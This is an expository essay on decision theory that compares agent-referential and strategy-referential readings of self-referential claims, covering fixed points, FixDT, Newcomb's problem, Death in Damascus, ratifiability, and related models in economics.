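Dennis uses this game for the opposite claim, "you are likely to guess right". He formalizes it as the claim that the world is one of the best for the agent's strategy. (The formula does not quite match the sentence. An agent that guesses 0 with probability 40% does best if the bit is 0, since that earns 0.8 instead of 0.6, but it then guesses right only 40% of the time. For definite guesses, the two agree.)

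This claim also never helps a suboptimal strategy. If σ′ beats σ in the best world for σ, then the best case for σ′ is better than the best case for σ. By Theorem 5, the agent-referential choice is compatible with the strategy-referential reading, but here that reading has several fixed points with different values.

Dennis gives the agent even prior odds between a bit that is definitely 0 and one that is definitely 1. He lists three fixed points. In the third, the agent guesses 0 half the time and believes that both bits are equally likely, but this is not a fixed point. At even odds, guessing 0 is worth 1 and guessing 1 is worth only 0.5, so tossing a fair coin is not a best response. The claim also rules out even odds, because the best world for a fair coin toss is the one where the bit is 0. In the correct third fixed point, the agent guesses 0 with probability 1/3 and believes that the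 bit is 0 with probability 1/3.

| Strategy | Probability that the bit is 0 | Expected utility | Reachable from even odds by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Always guess 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Guess 0 with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | No |

The value p = 1/3 is also the fixed point of the worst-case claim. At that value, the agent expects 2/3 in every world, so every world is both the best and the worst for it. The agent cannot reach this fixed point from even odds, because the claim then excludes nothing and the agent still prefers to guess 0.

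On the agent-referential reading, guessing 0 with probability p is worth the larger of 2p and 1 − p. This is highest at p = 1, so the agent guesses 0 and expects 2. On the strategy-referential reading, an agent that expects to guess 1 is as consistent as one that expects to guess 0. To make the readings match, Dennis adds a rule that a strategy-referential agent must choose the best fixed point when there are several. He calls the rule an additional normative commitment because the reading itself doesn't require it.

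The rule is hard to justify here, though it sounds harmless. Suppose the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and an adviser knows both the bit and how the agent will respond to the sentence "you are likely to guess right". The adviser says it exactly when it will be true. If the agent responds by guessing 0, the adviser speaks only when the bit is 0, and likewise for 1. The agent's rule determines what the agent can learn from the sentence, but it doesn't affect the bit.

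An agent that understands this can also learn from the adviser's silence. If it guesses 0 after hearing the claim and 1 after silence, it always guesses right and earns 2 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. It also averages 1.5 if it swaps the two guesses, so it gains nothing by choosing the better fixed point.

It can even do harm. Suppose the agent ignores silence and guesses 0, as it would without an adviser. If it also guesses 0 after hearing the claim, it averages 1. If it guesses 1 instead, it is always right and again averages 1.5. The fixed point that looks worse after the claim gives the better policy as judged before the claim, because the advice changes what the agent does only at that fixed point.

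The rule also needs to limit which fixed points count, because an agent free to choose any of them could believe whatever it liked. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the bit is 1 and hears a claim that is true in every case. It should guess 1, because that is worth 0.9 and guessing 0 is worth 0.2. But guessing 0 while being certain that the bit is 0 also meets the basic definition of a fixed point, and it is worth 2.

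Restricting the rule to fixed points that Bayes' rule can reach from the prior removes this problem. It also shows exactly when Dennis's rule works, at least for an agent whose prior does not depend on its strategy. After updating, the two readings give such an agent the same belief about the strategy it will play, so no reachable fixed point can be worth more than the agent-referential choice, which is the best strategy by that measure. If the agent-referential choice is a reachable fixed point, the rule selects it or an equally good strategy. If it is not, as with the broken engine, the rule cannot make the two readings recommend the same choice.

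### FixDT and beliefs that affect the world

Abram Demski's *FixDT* turns choosing the best fixed point into a complete decision theory. The name, short for "fixed-point decision theory", and many of the ideas come from Scott Garrabrant. Demski starts with magic that works only for people who believe in it, like the wall in *Harry Potter* that leads to a hidden railway platform. If you want to reach the platform, you should believe you can walk through the wall, because believing it makes it true.

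An agent in FixDT starts with a function b instead of a single set of probabilities. For any probabilities P that the agent might adopt, b(P) gives the probabilities of what would happen if it adopted them. The agent may settle only on probabilities that are accurate once it holds them, so that

b(P) = P.

Among these fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility. Demski calls the fixed-point requirement the epistemic constraint and the requirement to maximize expected utility the instrumental constraint. If b is continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one suitable P exists.

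This resembles Dennis's rule, but the two theories have different fixed points. Unlike Dennis's model, FixDT does not require the strategy to be a best response to the belief, because in FixDT actions depend on beliefs just as other things do. For instance, a robot's motor might turn on because the robot expects it to. The agent then chooses the best fixed point instead of choosing an action in the ordinary way.

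In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only fixed point on the strategy-referential reading, so a rule for choosing the best fixed point changes nothing. But a FixDT agent that believes the other player's probability of cooperating is tied to its own can adopt any shared probability, and it picks a high one, which gives the agent-referential answer. Demski doubts that this is much of an advance on evidential decision theory, because he knows of no result showing that agents would learn to cooperate this way.

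FixDT also has a better reason to prefer good fixed points when beliefs affect events. Demski imagines a news network whose reports about failing banks can start or prevent bank runs. If several forecasts would each prove accurate once published, the network can reasonably publish the one that predicts the fewest runs. However, nothing the agent believes can change the hidden bit. In FixDT, an ordinary belief about something like that is a constant function, which gives the same probabilities whatever the agent believes. This function has only one fixed point, so the agent has no opportunity for wishful thinking.

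Learning which fixed points exist is harder than choosing among them. Demski considers an agent that gives weight to both the true function and a false one that always moves probabilities halfway toward a bad fixed point. If the agent gives the false function enough weight, the good fixed point can disappear from its overall belief. The agent then settles on the bad one, where both functions make the same prediction. Nothing it observes there counts against the false function, so it never learns that the good fixed point was available.

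The prospects depend on whether a fixed point is attractive or repulsive. Near an attractive fixed point, a slightly wrong belief leads to an outcome even closer to the fixed point, so an agent that learns from the outcome moves toward it. Near a repulsive one, the outcome is further away than the belief was, and learning from it takes the agent further off. In the banking example, there are about 5% more runs each week than the network forecast. Honest reporters raise their next forecast to match, which causes more runs. The good outcome may be a fixed point, but the network moves away from it by correcting its forecasts in the ordinary way.

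The network's executives might ask for forecasts 10% below the honest figure. Demski objects that the published numbers would no longer be probabilities in the usual sense, and that viewers could notice the bias and correct for it. Whether this remedy works depends on how the world detects and responds to the agent's beliefs.

In "biased guess the bit", the mixed fixed point is repulsive. If the agent guesses 0 slightly more than a third of the time, the claim implies that the bit is 0, and the agent's best response is to guess 0 every time. If it guesses 0 slightly less than a third of the time, it ends up guessing 1 every time. Both definite guesses are attractive, so an agent that starts out planning to guess 1 and revises its plan step by step stays at the fixed point worth 1. It will find the one worth 2 only by comparing whole fixed points, as Dennis's rule requires.

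## Philosophical arguments over which reading is right

The two readings can recommend different choices in the cases that Theorem 5 does not cover, and the mathematics does not show which choice is right. If Dennis is right to compare the agent-referential reading to evidential decision theory and the strategy-referential reading to causal decision theory, philosophers have been arguing over much the same question since the 1970s.

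The two theories differ in how they weigh the possible outcomes of an act. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, start from the idea that someone facing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. If u(o) is the value of an outcome o, a causal agent values an act a at

Σ P(if I did a, o would happen) × u(o),

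and an evidential agent values it at

Σ P(o | a) × u(o).

The agent-referential update fits the second formula well. If B contains ordinary conditional probabilities before the claim, it still does afterward, and the agent is fully evidential. But the reading determines only how the agent treats the connection that the claim adds. An agent can ignore the correlation between smoking and cancer in Stern's example, as a causal agent would, and still apply the agent-referential reading to a remark about its car, which makes it causal about smoking and evidential about the car.

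Dennis's function B also has a precedent. Spohn's *Strategic Rationality* uses a model by Peter Fishburn in which the agent has a separate probability distribution for each course of action, but no probabilities for the courses of action themselves. Spohn adds the condition that whatever comes before an action must be probabilistically independent of it. The agent-referential update violates this condition in the engine example, because the fault was there before the repair. The strategy-referential update satisfies it, but requires the agent to have a belief about what it will do, which Spohn's model does not allow.

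### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave behind a second box, which always contains $1,000. The self-referential claim "the predictor has foreseen your choice" can express the predictor's skill. The next table gives each option's value in dollars.

| Option considered | Agent-referential | Strategy-referential, if it will take one box | Strategy-referential, if it will take both |
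|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

On the agent-referential reading, the agent takes one box. On the strategy-referential reading, an agent that expects to take one box believes that the million is there, so it prefers to take both boxes and get the extra $1,000 too. Taking both boxes is therefore the only fixed point, meaning the only choice the agent still prefers when it expects to make it.

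Randomising changes nothing. If the agent takes both boxes with probability p and the predictor expects this with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is

1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000p.

In units of $1,000, this is the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section with k = 1,000.

The predictor does not have to be perfect. Cooper and colleagues consider one that is right 75% of the time, so that one-boxers expect $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000. On the strategy-referential reading, an agent that will take both boxes thinks there is a 25% chance that the million is there. Taking one box would then be worth $250,000, which is $1,000 less than taking both, so the agent still takes both. An evidential agent takes one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate.

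Such a low threshold suggests that evidential agents should often act as if they faced a predictor. Lewis argued that two players in a prisoner's dilemma with similar stakes would easily exceed this threshold if they were reasonably alike. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, objects that being alike does not make two agents' choices correlated. Two identical coins in separate rooms will land heads about equally often, but the result of one toss gives no information about the other. "Your opponent is just like you" is therefore a weaker claim than "your opponent will play the same strategy as you".

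### The case for taking both boxes

The causal argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), Lewis argues from Newcomb's problem and similar cases that a theory of rational choice needs causal distinctions. Gaifman disagrees with the conclusion but illustrates the argument's appeal by imagining that the agent's friends can see into the opaque box from the other side. They all hope she will take both boxes, and she knows it.

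Stalnaker (1980), in a letter to Lewis, separates what the choice in Newcomb's problem indicates from what it changes. After taking both boxes, you should bet that you will not get the million, though if you had taken one box, you should have bet that you would. Stalnaker thinks this gives you no reason to wish you had chosen differently, because you could have changed only the fair odds, not the facts. The strategy-referential reading treats a claim about one's own strategy in the same way.

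One-boxers reply that they end up richer. According to Gaifman, Lewis answered this challenge, known as "why ain'cha rich?", by saying that it was not his fault, because someone who reasons as he does always finds the box empty. Gaifman accepts that the world can be unfair to intelligent or sane people, who can do nothing about it, but he objects that two-boxers could take one box. He compares them to a gambler who has seen a coin land tails 90 times in 100 tosses and keeps betting on heads at even odds because the coin looks symmetrical. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn writes that he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 but came to find the two-boxers' answer self-pitying.

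As with the chalkboards, the two groups faced different boxes, so their winnings do not show what either would have gained by choosing differently. Two-boxers always do better by $1,000 than one-boxers with the same contents in front of them, but a lifelong habit of one-boxing earns $999,000 more than a lifelong habit of two-boxing. The gambler comparison assumes that habits are the right thing to compare, which the causal theorist denies.

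A causal theorist can agree that an agent would benefit from becoming a one-boxer before the prediction, if that would influence the predictor. But Cooper and colleagues point out that this influence depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor examined the agent's DNA at birth, no later resolution could affect the prediction, and a causal agent would take both boxes even if it planned years in advance.

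### Counterfactuals that revise the past

Gibbard and Harper's formula relies on sentences of the form "if I did a, o would happen", which can themselves be ambiguous. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of someone who went to bed at midnight, got up at 8am, and says, "If I had got up at 6am, I would have gone to bed at 10pm." This sounds true if the person insists on eight hours of sleep. Philosophers call it a backtracking counterfactual because it revises the past to fit a supposition about a later time.

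If people in Newcomb's problem reason this way, "if I took one box, the predictor would have expected it" is true for everyone, and Gibbard and Harper's formula favours taking one box. Lewis thought we should normally read counterfactuals differently, keeping the past as it was until shortly before the supposed event and allowing a small breach of the laws of nature to bring the event about. The prediction then stays the same. Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended this backtracking reading for Newcomb's problem because the agent is confident the predictor was right.

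*Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that Gibbard and Harper's reading is faithful to English, but grants that they can stipulate what the conditional in their formula means. The stipulation makes the formula precise but does not explain why someone should base a decision on that conditional instead of the backtracking one. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst makes a related argument that causal theorists must either accept a theory much closer to evidential decision theory than it first appears, or stop defining their theory by counterfactuals.

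Gaifman makes a similar point about Lewis's account, on which a counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the closest possible worlds where its supposition holds. Suppose the million is in the box and the agent takes only that box. Gaifman thinks that only a view about causation can settle whether the million is also in the box in the closest world where she takes both, so appealing to possible worlds adds no independent reason to take both.

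The agent-referential reading resembles backtracking, since both keep choice and prediction matched when one imagines a different choice. But backtracking requires an explanation of how the past would have been different, such as the sleeper's fixed habit, and the chalkboard case has none. Someone who accepts backtracking can therefore deny that the writing on the board would have changed, while the agent-referential reading implies that it would have.

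### Choices that remain best once made

A causal agent chooses the act with the highest causal expected utility given its current beliefs. On the strategy-referential reading, the act must also remain best once the agent believes it will perform it. Richard Jeffrey, whose work gave evidential decision theory its standard form, proposed this requirement in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) and called acts that meet it ratifiable. To test an act, the agent supposes that it has finally decided on it and asks whether some other act would be better.

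The requirement makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better in every case, but it does in the first section's example, where someone studied the agent and then set a bit before the agent guessed it. The table gives the chance that each guess is right.

| What the agent believes about its guess | Chance that 0 is right | Chance that 1 is right |
|---|---|---|
| It will guess 0 | 65% | 35% |
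| It will guess 1 | 30% | 70% |
| It has a 6 in 7 chance of guessing 0 | 60% | 40% |

As before, a causal agent guesses 0, using the last row, and an evidential agent guesses 1. Both guesses are ratifiable, because each is the better guess once the agent has decided on it. The three criteria therefore give different answers in this example, and the strategy-referential reading agrees with ratifiability, not with plain causal decision theory.

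Jeffrey's ratifiability test most closely matches the fixed points that Bayes' rule can reach. The test uses the agent's own beliefs, conditional on its having made its decision, while Dennis's basic definition of a fixed point accepts any belief that satisfies the claim. This difference explains why, in the engine example, a fixed point exists but no plan is ratifiable for an agent with the original prior.

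### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper's paper also contains the classic case in which no definite choice is ratifiable. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already predicted which he will do and will meet him in that city.

On the strategy-referential reading, the claim "Death will play your strategy" does have a fixed point if the man can randomise. The following numbers are worked out here. Let survival be worth 10 and the journey to Aleppo cost 1. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability p and Death goes there with probability q, his expected utility is

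10[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q] − p.

At a fixed point, the man must be indifferent between the two cities, because otherwise he would choose one of them for certain. This happens when

10(1 − q) − 1 = 10q,

so q is 0.45. The claim makes p equal to q, and the plan is worth 4.5.

On the agent-referential reading, q changes along with p, so the expected utility is 20p(1 − p) − p. This is highest at p = 0.475, where it equals 4.5125. The man goes to Aleppo slightly more often than at the fixed point because this also makes Death more likely to go there, which helps him because he is still more likely to stay in Damascus.

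Both answers assume that Death can predict the man's probabilities but not the result of his coin toss. If Death is certain to be in the city where the man ends up, randomising cannot save him. Dennis's model cannot represent this case for a randomised strategy, because it draws the agent's action and the unknown parameter independently.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares object that the usual solutions to such problems are unstable, because confidence in either choice makes the other look better. They offer functional decision theory as an alternative to both older theories. Roughly, an agent following it chooses the output of its decision procedure, knowing that the same output also determines what an accurate predictor expects. On this theory, if Death is certain to find him, the man should stay in Damascus to avoid a pointless journey. The agent-referential reading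 also implies that he should stay if he must choose a city outright, since staying is then worth 0 and leaving −1.

Other philosophers keep the causal theory and study how an agent's beliefs change while it deliberates. Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of small steps. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each option, works out what those probabilities indicate about the world, and raises the probability of any option that looks better than its current mixture. It repeats this until the probabilities stop changing.

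With the payoffs above, a man who thinks he is equally likely to stay or leave values staying at 5 and leaving at 4, so he becomes less inclined to leave. If he thinks there is a 40% chance he will leave, he values staying at 4 and leaving at 5, so he becomes more inclined to leave. If he adjusts in small enough steps, he reaches a 45% chance of leaving, where both options are worth 4.5, but large steps may make him jump back and forth.

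This state is a deliberational equilibrium. The 45% can be his degree of belief about which city he will choose, so he does not need a coin. Frank Arntzenius holds that rational deliberation should end in such a state, in which the agent has no reason to regret its current inclinations. James Joyce argues in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012) that the agent should compare its options only after it has used all the evidence deliberation provides. At the equilibrium the two cities are equally good, so the man may choose either. He will regret his choice afterward, but Joyce does not think this makes the choice irrational, because the regret relies on information the man could not use beforehand.

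### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

Gaifman thinks the circularity itself is a mistake and compares these problems to the liar paradox. In one of his puzzles, Adam can take one or two boxes, each containing $10, and a trustworthy man promises him $100 more if he acts irrationally. Taking one box to get the bonus would be rational, so it would forfeit the bonus. If that makes taking both boxes the irrational choice, the same argument applies to that choice. Gaifman concludes that Adam cannot use the promise in his deliberation and should ignore it and take the $20, although an observer can judge afterward whether he earned the bonus.

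His next puzzle involves ordinary advice. Eve is inclined to lend $1,000 to Clive, who promises to return it with $500 in interest. Cassandra, who is good at predicting people, warns her that he probably won't keep his promise. She adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's probabilities a weight of 80% and her own earlier ones 20%, which makes lending worth −0.86. But if she declines, she proves the second prediction wrong, and Cassandra's weight falls to 70%. Lending is then worth 0.36. If she lends the money, Cassandra's record improves and lending looks bad again. (The two values follow from utilities and probabilities that Gaifman gives in a footnote.)

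Gaifman's solution is that Eve cannot use an expert's advice to make a choice while also using that choice as evidence about the expert. She should leave the second prediction out of her deliberation, keep the weight at 80% and decline. His general rule, the acyclicity principle, is that an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the available options but not to the agent's choosing one of them. He makes an exception for what the choice will signal to other people. In probabilistic terms, the agent's choice must be independent of every event that the agent thinks the choice has no bearing on.

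In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out the argument "we reason alike, so if I cooperate, my twin will too". But Gaifman allows the agent to cooperate if independent facts show that the players' actions tend to match. In Newcomb's problem, he supposes that the agent has watched many rounds and seen that one-boxers nearly always find the money. He concludes that she should take one box, treating her choice as having a bearing on the contents of the box even though the prediction is in the past. So the principle does not settle Newcomb's problem by itself, because the agent first has to decide what her choice has a bearing on, and causal theorists would answer that differently.

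The principle has clearer consequences for the broken engine, although Gaifman does not discuss such a case. The agent's choice of repair does not affect what was already wrong with the engine. The principle forbids both updates, because the agent-referential update makes the fault depend on the choice and the strategy-referential update treats the agent's forecast of its own choice as evidence about the fault. The agent may use the remark only if it can restate the remark without mentioning its own choice, for example as "the fault is not one of the four you consider most likely".

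### Spohn's causal case for one-boxing

Spohn defends one-boxing within causal decision theory. He argues that the usual causal graphs leave out the decision, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act. In what he calls a reflexive decision graph, the decision has its own node, with an arrow to the act. If another arrow goes from the decision to the prediction, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill it. The decision comes before both the prediction and the act, so no influence travels back in time.

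The idea is clearer in Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon you have nothing left to gain by drinking, so it seems you can't intend to drink the night before. But for Spohn, a real decision includes a refusal to reconsider. Your decision before midnight then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and it is worth making because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness.

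In his treatment of smoking, Spohn distinguishes a common cause that is the decision itself from one that influences the decision. The earlier comparison between the copied program and Stern's genetic condition lacked this distinction. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that you should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person should not want to smoke, and so should not smoke.

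By this test, Dennis's graph for the copied program belongs with the gene, because no arrow runs from the agent's decision to its opponent. To get cooperation from Spohn's argument, one would have to treat the program and the decision as a single node. This is not unreasonable, since the program fully determines the decision, but the original graph does not require it. (For games between two players, Spohn has a separate proposal, called dependency equilibria.)

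The argument also requires that the agent in Newcomb's problem made its decision before the prediction, although in the story the agent starts thinking only when it sees the boxes. Spohn replies that a person can be committed to a choice without having considered it, just as most people believed, before anyone asked them, that there were no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

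### Causal reasoning with beliefs about simulation

Cooper and colleagues do not need an early decision, because their agent thinks it may be the predictor's simulation. With equal odds of being the simulation and the real agent, taking one box has a causal advantage of

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

They imagine that the predictor that is right 75% of the time tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result. The agent's chance of being the simulation is then 1/4 or 1/3, depending on one's position in a philosophical dispute over such cases. The agent should take one box either way.

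They next ask how far the method extends, using a function that gives another agent's strategy for each strategy of one's own. If this function is differentiable, there are always suitable beliefs on which causal decision theory permits the policy that is best in advance. But it may permit others too. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, Dorothea's twin Theodora makes her decision twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so on both occasions. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

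1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea therefore thinks there is a 6 in 7 chance that she is one of the six simulations. Three of her policies are ratifiable, and the paper identifies the best and the worst. The values in the table follow from the paper's formula.

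| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is the best policy available and the middle one is the worst. The worst policy can pass the causal test because the test checks only whether a small change of policy would help, and a very small change makes almost no difference at the bottom or top of a curve. Dorothea would still need a rule for choosing the best ratifiable policy, like the one Dennis adds for fixed points.

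The method also has limits. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the function can jump, an agent reasoning causally sometimes cannot justify the best advance policy with any sensible beliefs about who it is. Sensible beliefs here give some probability to being each exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise. They also define the best advance policy in evidential terms, so someone who rejects that standard can accept their theorems and still take both boxes.

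### Ordinary advice

Neither Spohn's argument nor the simulation argument applies directly to the friend with the broken engine, because his decision did not cause the fault and nobody simulated him to produce it. A causal theorist would say that the fault is already there and that the remark "you will not be able to fix it" is useful only as evidence about the fault. An evidential theorist would agree that the friend cannot change the fault, but would treat each repair he considers as evidence about it if the remark links the two.

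How much this disagreement matters depends on why the adviser made the remark. The next table applies the earlier probabilities and payoffs to three possible reasons, none of which comes from Dennis.

| When the adviser makes the remark | What the friend learns | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| When the repair he was planning would fail | There is no water in the fuel | Clear the air intake |
| When the fault is the spark plug or the timing, which he would never suspect | Each of these has a 50% chance | Pay the mechanic |
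| When the remark will be true of whatever he does after hearing it | Depends on what he will do | Depends on the reading |

In the first two cases, causal and evidential theorists can give the same advice. The adviser has responded to a fact about the engine, and once the friend has taken that fact into account, his choice gives him no further evidence about the fault. The second case also fits Dennis's point that people usually mean such a remark to hold after the hearer has thought about it, since the adviser is confident that the friend will not find the fault however often he changes his plan. Everyday advice therefore brings the two theories into conflict less often than Dennis suggests, because they conflict only when the adviser is of the third kind.

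With that kind of adviser, an evidential theorist who considers only definite actions tells the friend to pay, because any repair he chose would be evidence that something else was wrong. A causal theorist who requires ratifiability has no stable plan to offer, as the engine example showed. But the friend can still reach a deliberational equilibrium, by a calculation worked out here. Suppose he is unsure whether he will end up paying or draining the fuel, and let y be his probability of draining it. If he will drain it, the remark rules out water in the fuel. If he will pay, it rules out nothing, and water keeps its 90%. Overall, he gives it a probability of

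0.9(1 − y).

Draining the fuel is worth as much as paying when this equals 80%, so y is 1/9. Draining looks better if y is lower and paying looks better if it is higher, so small adjustments lead him to 1/9. Unlike in the earlier coin toss, he will carry out a definite plan and is only unsure which one.

On Joyce's view, the friend may now pay the mechanic, but he may equally well drain the fuel. If he pays, he will again be 90% sure there was water in the fuel and think that draining it would have been worth 2.5 more.

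## The same choice of reading in economics, and experiments on people

Economists also have to decide what stays the same when someone considers a change of plan. In a Nash equilibrium, each player compares their own strategy with the alternatives while holding the other players' strategies fixed, which matches the strategy-referential reading. In other economic models, the rest of the situation changes along with the choice, which matches the agent-referential reading. The comparison is only structural, since these economists do not use Dennis's terms. In some of the second group of models, the choice causes the other changes, so matching the agent-referential reading does not make a model evidential.

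### Players who can see through each other

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop the assumption that a change of strategy leaves the other players unaffected. Let μ be a player's belief about what the others will play, and let μ(σ′) be her belief about what they would play if she switched to σ′. Her strategy σ is rational if

u(σ, μ) ≥ u(σ′, μ(σ′)) for every alternative σ′.

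If μ(σ′) always equals μ, this is the ordinary test. If μ(σ′) always has the opponent playing σ′ too, it gives the agent-referential value of each alternative.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two firms that can cooperate or sue each other. Suing brings a reward r, and being sued costs p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. Suppose each firm will sue if it learns that the other is suing, and will otherwise cooperate. Suing is then worth r − pε and cooperating is worth 0, so both firms cooperate if pε is greater than r. With r = 1 and p = 2, the payoffs are Dennis's with 2 subtracted from each, and the firms cooperate only if a leak is more likely than not. A causal decision theorist would accept this reasoning, since the leak causes the other firm to sue.

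Halpern and Pass also work out which strategies survive if everyone is rational, would still think the others were rational after switching strategy, and so on. If switching doesn't change the others' strategies and beliefs, only the usual "rationalizable" strategies survive, which in the prisoner's dilemma means only defection. If switching can change them in any way, a strategy is eliminated only when its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperating earns at most 0 and suing earns at least r − p, so cooperation survives unless r is greater than p. The two readings began to disagree at this same boundary in the earlier generalisation of the dilemma.

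### Dependency, Kantian reasoning and the twins

A 2018 version of the paper names Spohn's dependency equilibria as perhaps the closest relative of this model. As Halpern and Pass describe them, a player may have a different belief about the opponent for each of her own actions. In an equilibrium, every action the players might take has the highest expected utility, with each action's utility calculated from the belief that goes with it. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma if each player thinks the other would almost certainly match her action. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the concept allows cooperation but doesn't require it.

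The economist John Roemer derives cooperation without assuming any such belief. In the simplest version of his Kantian equilibrium, each player asks which strategy they would most like everyone to play. In a made-up example, two fishers choose efforts x and y, and the first earns x(12 − x − y), with a matching formula for the second. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose 4 and each earn 16. If each fisher instead asks what effort they would most like them both to make, both choose 3 and each earn 18. Either could then earn 20.25 by raising their own effort to 4.5, as long as the other stayed at 3.

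Roemer's fishers need not think the other fisher would copy such a deviation. They evaluate options according to the agent-referential reading, but as a rule for cooperating rather than a prediction. Someone can therefore accept his account of how people cooperate and still hold that an individual could gain by breaking the rule.

A more ambitious argument is that rationality alone leads to cooperation. Two rational players in a symmetrical game will reason the same way and make the same choice, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, and both players prefer the first. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the fallacy of the twins. He accepts that rational players will make the same choice, but denies that this limits the options each should compare. To find out whether cooperation is rational, a player has to ask what would happen if she alone defected. If the players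 could not choose differently from each other, they would be playing a different game with only one decision in it.

Binmore's objection defeats the argument from symmetry but not every argument for cooperation. Some mechanism, such as a leak, could still make the other player respond. The objection also does not rule out dependency equilibria, where the players start by believing that their actions are correlated instead of deducing it from their shared rationality. Causal theorists still doubt that players should act on such a correlation.

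### Other people's expectations and one's own

In ordinary game theory, payoffs depend on what people do. In psychological games, which Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti introduced in 1989, payoffs can also depend on what people believe. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (2020) gives the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. Her utility is the money she keeps minus the shortfall multiplied by her sensitivity to guilt.

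Suppose she has $20, her sensitivity is 2 and the driver expects $5. Tipping $5 is worth 15 to her. Tipping nothing leaves her with $20 but causes 10 units of guilt, so it is worth 10. Tipping $10 is also worth 10, so she tips $5. If the driver's expectation is always correct, any tip from nothing to the full $20 is a fixed point. But if the expectation changed with the tip she was considering, she would never feel guilty and would tip nothing.

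Economists use the first calculation because she cannot change the driver's expectation. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) treats the other person's belief like an unknown fact about the world. A player who cares about it has to estimate it, but does not alter it by acting.

The choice is less obvious when the expectation is the player's own. Battigalli and Dufwenberg consider someone who can keep a sure amount or bet on a coin toss that pays 2 or 0, and who is disappointed by any payoff below what she expected. Let the sure amount be 0.6 and let each unit of disappointment cost 2. Their formula then gives these values:

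| Her plan | Keep the 0.6 | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Bet | −0.2 | 0 |

Both plans are stable if her expectation stays fixed when she considers deviating. If her expectation follows her choice, she compares 0.6 with 0 and keeps the money. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out this difference. They compare the payoff with what she expected before choosing, while in the original models of disappointment, by Bell in 1985 and Loomes and Sugden in 1986, the standard of comparison depends on the actual choice.

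With a small change to the example, no definite plan is stable. Suppose the sure amount is 0.5, shortfalls of up to 0.5 do not bother her, and each unit beyond that subtracts 4 from an outcome's value. Betting is then worth 1 if she plans to keep the money, so she would rather bet, but it is worth 0 if she plans to bet, so she would rather keep the money. If she thinks she is equally likely to choose either, both options are worth 0.5, by this report's own calculation. Like the man in Death in Damascus, she can reach an equilibrium only by being unsure what she will do.

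### Buying something for more than it is worth

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) applies this idea to consumers. A buyer's utility is the value of what she ends up with plus her gains or losses compared with what she recently expected. She counts the item and the money separately, and losses weigh more than gains.

Write U(F | G) for the utility of getting F after expecting G. A plan F is a personal equilibrium if

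U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F) for every alternative F′.

Her expectation stays at F while she considers F′. In Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, a second concept, choice-acclimating personal equilibrium, instead requires

U(F | F) ≥ U(F′ | F′) for every alternative F′.

Here F′ counts both as what she gets and as what she expected to get, just as σ appears twice in Dennis's U(σ, B(σ)).

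For example, a buyer might value an item at 8 when its price is 10. Gains and losses relative to what she expected get the same weight as consumption, except that losses count double. If she expected to buy and does, she gets 8 − 10 = −2, with no gain or loss. If she expected to buy and doesn't, she gains the 10 she saves but loses an item worth 8, which counts as 16, so she gets 10 − 16 = −6. If she expected not to buy and doesn't, she gets 0. If she expected not to buy but does, she gets the same −2 from the purchase, plus a gain of 8 and a loss of 10 that counts as 20, for a total of −2 + 8 − 20 = −14.

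| What she expected | Buy | Do not buy |
|---|---|---|
| To buy | −2 | −6 |
| Not to buy | −14 | 0 |

Both plans are personal equilibria. She might buy something she values at less than its price merely because she has got used to the idea of having it. If her expectation changes with her choice, she compares −2 from buying with 0 from not buying, and does not buy.

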